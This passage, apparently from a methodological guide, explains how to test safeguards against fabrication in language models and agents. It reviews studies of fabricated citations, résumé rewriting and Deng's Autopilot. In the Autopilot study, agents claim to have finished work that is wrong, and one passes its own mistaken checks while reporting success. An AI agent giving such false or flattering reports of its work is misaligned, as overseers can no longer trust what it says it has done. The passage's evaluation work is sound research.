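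reduction = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here the reduction is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 6 to 14. Two separate sets of 300 requests with the same error rates would give a wider interval, from about 4 to 16.

Models can answer the same request differently each time, so each arm should run every request more than once. With *k* runs per request in each arm, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

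(variance of the effect between requests + variance between runs / *k*) / *n*

More runs per request shrink only the second term, so after a few repeats it is better to add new requests. The analysis must keep all runs of a request together, as with the earlier intervals for human labels.

Labellers should not know whether an output came from the model with the safeguard or without it, but the safeguard may leave traces, such as the remark "I could not verify this reference". The tester can remove such remarks if they don't affect the label. She can also ask the labellers afterwards to guess which version produced each output, and check whether they do better than chance.

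### Labels from outside the system

The ground truth must not come from the safeguard. Suppose the institute's safeguard looks up every reference in Crossref and deletes those it can't find. If the tester labels the summaries with the same lookup, she will find no invented citations in the protected arm, even if some remain because they match a Crossref record. When the safeguard deletes a reference to a real paper that Crossref lacks, it will appear to have prevented a fabrication.

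Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani's test of a filter nearly has this problem. The filter blocks an answer if no program has returned a result and the answer contains a written-out program call or certain predicted values. They applied it to 755 saved answers from the baseline without programs, and it blocked all 612 that contained invented calls. This was almost guaranteed, because the filter's rule nearly matches the definition of the fabrication. With the neutral prompt, where the fabrications took other forms, it caught only 14% of the unsupported answers that did not admit that no model was available. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani raised this to 62% with two extra rules, but they added the rules after running the neutral-prompt baselines and tested them on the same answers, so the filter may do worse on new ones.

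Applying a filter to saved answers keeps the answers the same in both arms, so chance differences between runs can't affect the comparison. This method works only for safeguards that act on finished output, not for those that change what the model writes, such as a guardrail prompt.

The protected model should not supply the labels either, because it may miss its own mistakes. In the same study, two instances of Claude rated 260 runs of the assistant, which is also built on Claude. The raters did not see the question type, and their kappa was 0.78 on most of these runs. Hiding the question type prevents some biases, but it can't remove errors that the raters share with the assistant. The study's numerical checks avoid this problem by comparing the assistant's figures with the programs' actual output.

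### How an instrument can create an effect

Even an independent detector can mislead if the safeguard changes how well the detector works. Suppose the institute uses 1,000 requests on obscure topics to test a prompt that asks for full bibliographic details. The model invents references in 20% of the summaries with or without the prompt, but with the prompt, the invented references have plausible volume and page numbers. The detector's sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.60, while its specificity stays at 0.90 (all figures are illustrative).

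| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an invented citation | 200 | 200 |
| Faulty summaries flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Clean summaries flagged | 80 | 80 |
| **Measured fabrication rate** | **26%** | **20%** |

Measured fabrication falls by 6 points, although nothing has improved. An ordinary significance test on the two rates would give a p-value of about 0.001, because it only checks whether chance could explain the difference in flags.

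Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. In each arm, the instrument's bias is

bias = false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate) − miss rate × true rate

and the measured difference between the arms equals the true difference plus the difference between their biases. In the example, the bias is 0.10 × 0.80 − 0.10 × 0.20 = +6 points without the prompt and 0.10 × 0.80 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 0 with it.

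A detection tool biases the comparison less when its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so it is too small but has the right sign. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10% is measured as a fall from 26% to 18%.

If a judge's accuracy differs between the two arms, the measured effect can have the wrong sign. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a judge that normally passes 90% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones. A change to the system raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%, but the judge passes only 87% of good answers in the new arm. The measured pass rate therefore falls by 0.25 points, and adding more tasks would not correct this error.

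Crayton looked for such effects in six models' answers to questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. The models answered under several prompts, and an automatic scorer that combined rules with an LLM judge recorded whether they made unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer's F1 was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. With only 48 answers per prompt, this variation could be due to chance.

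A second sample gives stronger evidence because it compares prompts on the same 300 combinations of model and question. The scorer measured 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral request to reconsider. An LLM rater found only 2.3 points more (interval −3.2 to 7.8). The difference between the two estimates was 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Both of Crayton's raters were LLMs, so this shows that the instruments disagree, and people would have to label the answers to establish which was right.

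The remedy is to have people label a random sample from each arm, preferably on the same requests. If the institute had 300 summaries from each arm labelled, people might find 60 faulty ones in each. The detector would have flagged about 54 of the 60 without the prompt and 36 with it. The labels would therefore reveal a drop in sensitivity of about 30 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 45 points.

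The tester can then apply the earlier corrections separately to each arm, but the corrections require enough labels. When Crayton corrected another comparison using 48 labelled answers per prompt, the estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Finding a serious fault in the instrument can take far fewer human labels than measuring a modest effect of the safeguard.

### An agent that must pass its checks

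*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) tested a safeguard for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. An agent working unattended may claim to have finished when it hasn't. The safeguard, Autopilot, first has a language model turn the task into a plan with an executable check for every step. An audit then compares the plan with the task. If the plan passes, the agent starts work, and it can report "done" only after the checks have passed. Otherwise the run ends in a stall.

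Deng compared Autopilot with two other systems, Reflexion and StateFlow. In Reflexion, a model reviews its attempts and tries again, while StateFlow guides a model through a series of defined states. The 70 programming tasks were 50 from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and 20 small tasks with traps. Three models ran each task five times under every system, or 1,050 runs per system.

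| Outcome | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success, work correct | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Claimed success, work wrong | 10 (0.95%) | 85 (8.10%) | 263 (25.05%) |
| Work correct, no claim | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stalled | 928 | 674 | 488 |

(Deng's table lists 85 true successes for Autopilot, but the row then adds up to 1,055. The success rates for the two groups of tasks imply 80, which gives the right total.)

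The labels came from separate scoring tests rather than Autopilot's own checks, which can miss errors in the plan. In an early trial with a weak model, the task asked for a file called `hello.py`, but the plan specified `hellopy.py`. The agent passed every check in its plan and reported success, and only the separate tests detected the mistake.

Deng also made sure that the scoring tests catch known faults by running them on programs with typical mistakes. One such program joins file paths in a way that lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder. Like testing a detector on planted errors, this shows that the tests catch those faults, but not that they accept every correct program. For instance, the scoring test for a shared counter requires an explicit synchronisation command in the code, so it could reject a program that is safe for another reason. SWE-bench tasks can also have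 the flawed tests described earlier.

The larger problem is that the systems differ in more than the safeguard. Deng describes StateFlow as Autopilot without the required checks, and concludes that the difference between them isolates the effect of those checks. But only Autopilot had the plan audit, which stopped 866 of its 1,050 runs before the agent did any work, including at least 683 of the 750 SWE-bench runs. The audit may therefore account for much of the drop in false claims. To separate the effects, Deng would have to run Autopilot with only the audit, with only the required checks, with both, and with neither.

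In a small trial that changed only the audit, the weakest model attempted seven tasks under Autopilot with and without the audit. With the audit, false successes fell from three to none, but true successes also fell from two to none because all seven runs stalled.

The five repeats also provide less evidence than five independent runs would. Deng set the temperature (how randomly a model chooses its words) to zero, so the repeats may have been very similar. The published intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every combination of task, model and repeat as a separate unit. Wider intervals would hardly weaken the evidence for the 24-point gap between Autopilot and StateFlow. On the 20 small tasks, though, the gap was only 1.7 points, and even the published interval includes zero.

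A comparison can fail without any visible fault in the labels. This happened in the first round of testing, when the software rejected a command-line option, so no model ran. The scripts still ended normally, the test system recorded "done", and the scoring tests found no working program, so both rivals appeared to fabricate in every run. Deng noticed because a rate of 100% was implausible, and warns that a bug producing 30% might have gone unnoticed. Reading a few outputs from each arm would have revealed the error.

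Deng fixed the error and reran both rival systems, Reflexion and StateFlow, but kept the earlier Autopilot results. The fix also changed how the rivals report success. Reflexion now reports whether it has finished, while StateFlow must reach its final state, so a "claim" does not mean quite the same thing in every system.

### Correct, wrong and withheld answers

A system that attempts less will usually make fewer mistakes. Suppose the institute compares two safeguards on 1,000 requests:

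| Safeguard | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Wrong, of all requests | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Withholds half the answers at random | 400 | 100 | 500 | 10% | 20% |
| Withholds mostly wrong answers | 780 | 100 | 120 | 10% | 11% |

Both safeguards halve the number of wrong answers, but the first doesn't make the remaining answers any more reliable. Giving only the 10% would hide this difference, so a report should give all three counts, or at least the error rate among answers and the coverage, meaning the share of requests that got an answer.

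Which system is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c* and a withheld one counts as zero, then

value = correct answers − *c* × wrong answers

Without a safeguard the value is 800 − 200*c*, and with random withholding it is half that. Random withholding is therefore an improvement only if *c* is above 4, but then answering nothing would be better still. The selective safeguard is better than no safeguard if *c* is above 0.2, and better than answering nothing if *c* is below 7.8.

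By the same calculation, Autopilot has a higher value than StateFlow if the harm of a false success is more than about 0.84 times the benefit of a true one. This threshold is low for agents that work unattended. Overall, 11% of Autopilot's success claims were false, compared with 48% for Reflexion and 47% for StateFlow. But all of Autopilot's true successes were on the small tasks. It claimed success in only five of the 750 SWE-bench runs, and all five claims were false. An agent that always stalled would have been just as useful on those tasks and made no false claims.

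Because the requests are paired, the institute can look up what the model wrote in the unprotected arm for the 120 requests whose summaries the safeguard withheld. If 100 of those summaries were faulty, the safeguard is picking out likely errors. If only 24 were, it is doing no better than chance.

Someone still has to define what counts as a withheld answer, because a model may refuse outright, answer only part of a question, or warn that it doesn't know and then guess. In *AgentAM*, a model without programs was instructed to admit that it had none. In 70% of the runs where it was asked for predictions, it admitted this and then gave estimates. Automatic labels for refusals can also differ widely. In one set of GPT-4o-mini conversations in *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed models, the main labelling procedure found 978 refusals and a second classifier found 339. The human-labelled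 samples should therefore include withheld answers.

### A guardrail prompt and a human reviewer

Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, compared two safeguards for a system that rewrites résumés to suit a job description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote ten invented résumés for two jobs each, three times per condition. In one condition, the prompt forbade unsupported additions and exaggeration. In another, a person corrected the résumés produced with the baseline prompt.

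| | No safeguard | Guardrail prompt | Before human review | After human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with at least one unsupported claim | 96.7% | 50.0% | 96.7% | 75.0% |
| Unsupported claims per output | 6.80 | 0.92 | 6.88 | 2.82 |

The first row understates the reviewer's effect, because a résumé that goes from seven unsupported claims to one still counts as faulty. The reviewer also removed every invented identity, such as a made-up name. Most job descriptions asked for something that the candidate's résumé explicitly lacked, and before review, 47% of the outputs for these jobs implied that the candidate had it. The share with this serious error was 2% after review and 5% with the guardrail prompt. The difference between the two safeguards in the first row was not statistically significant, and Takano did not test them together.

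"Fabrication" in this study includes invented facts, exaggerated claims, and dropped qualifiers, such as leaving out "basic" before a skill. The criterion is therefore close to faithfulness to the original résumé.

An LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, produced all the labels behind these percentages. It comes from a different company than the model under test, which reduces the risk of shared errors. It had the original résumé, a list of the résumé's true claims and a list of plausible qualifications that the candidate lacked. Takano checked 20 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 17. After re-examining the three disagreements, Takano concluded that the judge was right on 18 of the 20.

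The sample included only five outputs from the guardrail arm, too few to show that the judge was equally accurate in both arms. The judge labelled four of the five correctly, and the 95% interval for its accuracy in that arm runs from 38% to 96%. Its accuracy may differ between arms because a model told not to exaggerate may still do so in subtler ways. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 on the guardrail outputs, a measured rate of 50% would mean a true rate of 80%. There is no evidence that this happened, but a larger human-labelled sample from each arm could rule it out.

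The labels for the human-review arm were less independent because Takano was both the reviewer being tested and the person who checked the judge. Takano could easily miss an unsupported claim during the check after missing it as a reviewer. Takano and the judge also worked from the same list of true claims, so an error in that list could mislead both. Recruiters would not normally have such a list, although candidates checking their own résumés would know what they had done.

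According to the judge, the outputs kept 97.6% of the original claims without a safeguard, 99.2% with the guardrail prompt and 99.4% after human review. Nobody checked these judgments against human ones, but they suggest that the safeguards reduced unsupported claims without simply shortening the résumés or losing real information.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. If a classifier blocks most answers about hacking, a test of the finished product shows little about how well the model can hack. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has tested a model with the developer's protective classifiers switched off. Such a test estimates what could happen if the classifiers failed or someone bypassed them, rather than how often ordinary users will receive harmful output.

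The results of testing a deployed product apply only to the configuration tested. A low error rate may depend on a filter that another company using the same model does not have. A report of the test should therefore list which safeguards were on and which were off. Testers can rarely turn off every safeguard, because they can disable a classifier but not the tendency to refuse that a model learned in training. A model that refuses a task in a capability test may still be able to do it, so testers should count the answer as withheld rather than as a failure.

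The distinction also matters for testing detectors. In an earlier example, the institute's detector caught nearly all wholly invented citations but only 60% of those made by corrupting a real reference. If the finished product uses a database lookup to remove every wholly invented citation, only the corrupted ones will reach the detector, and its sensitivity in use will be 60%, however well it did on raw model output.
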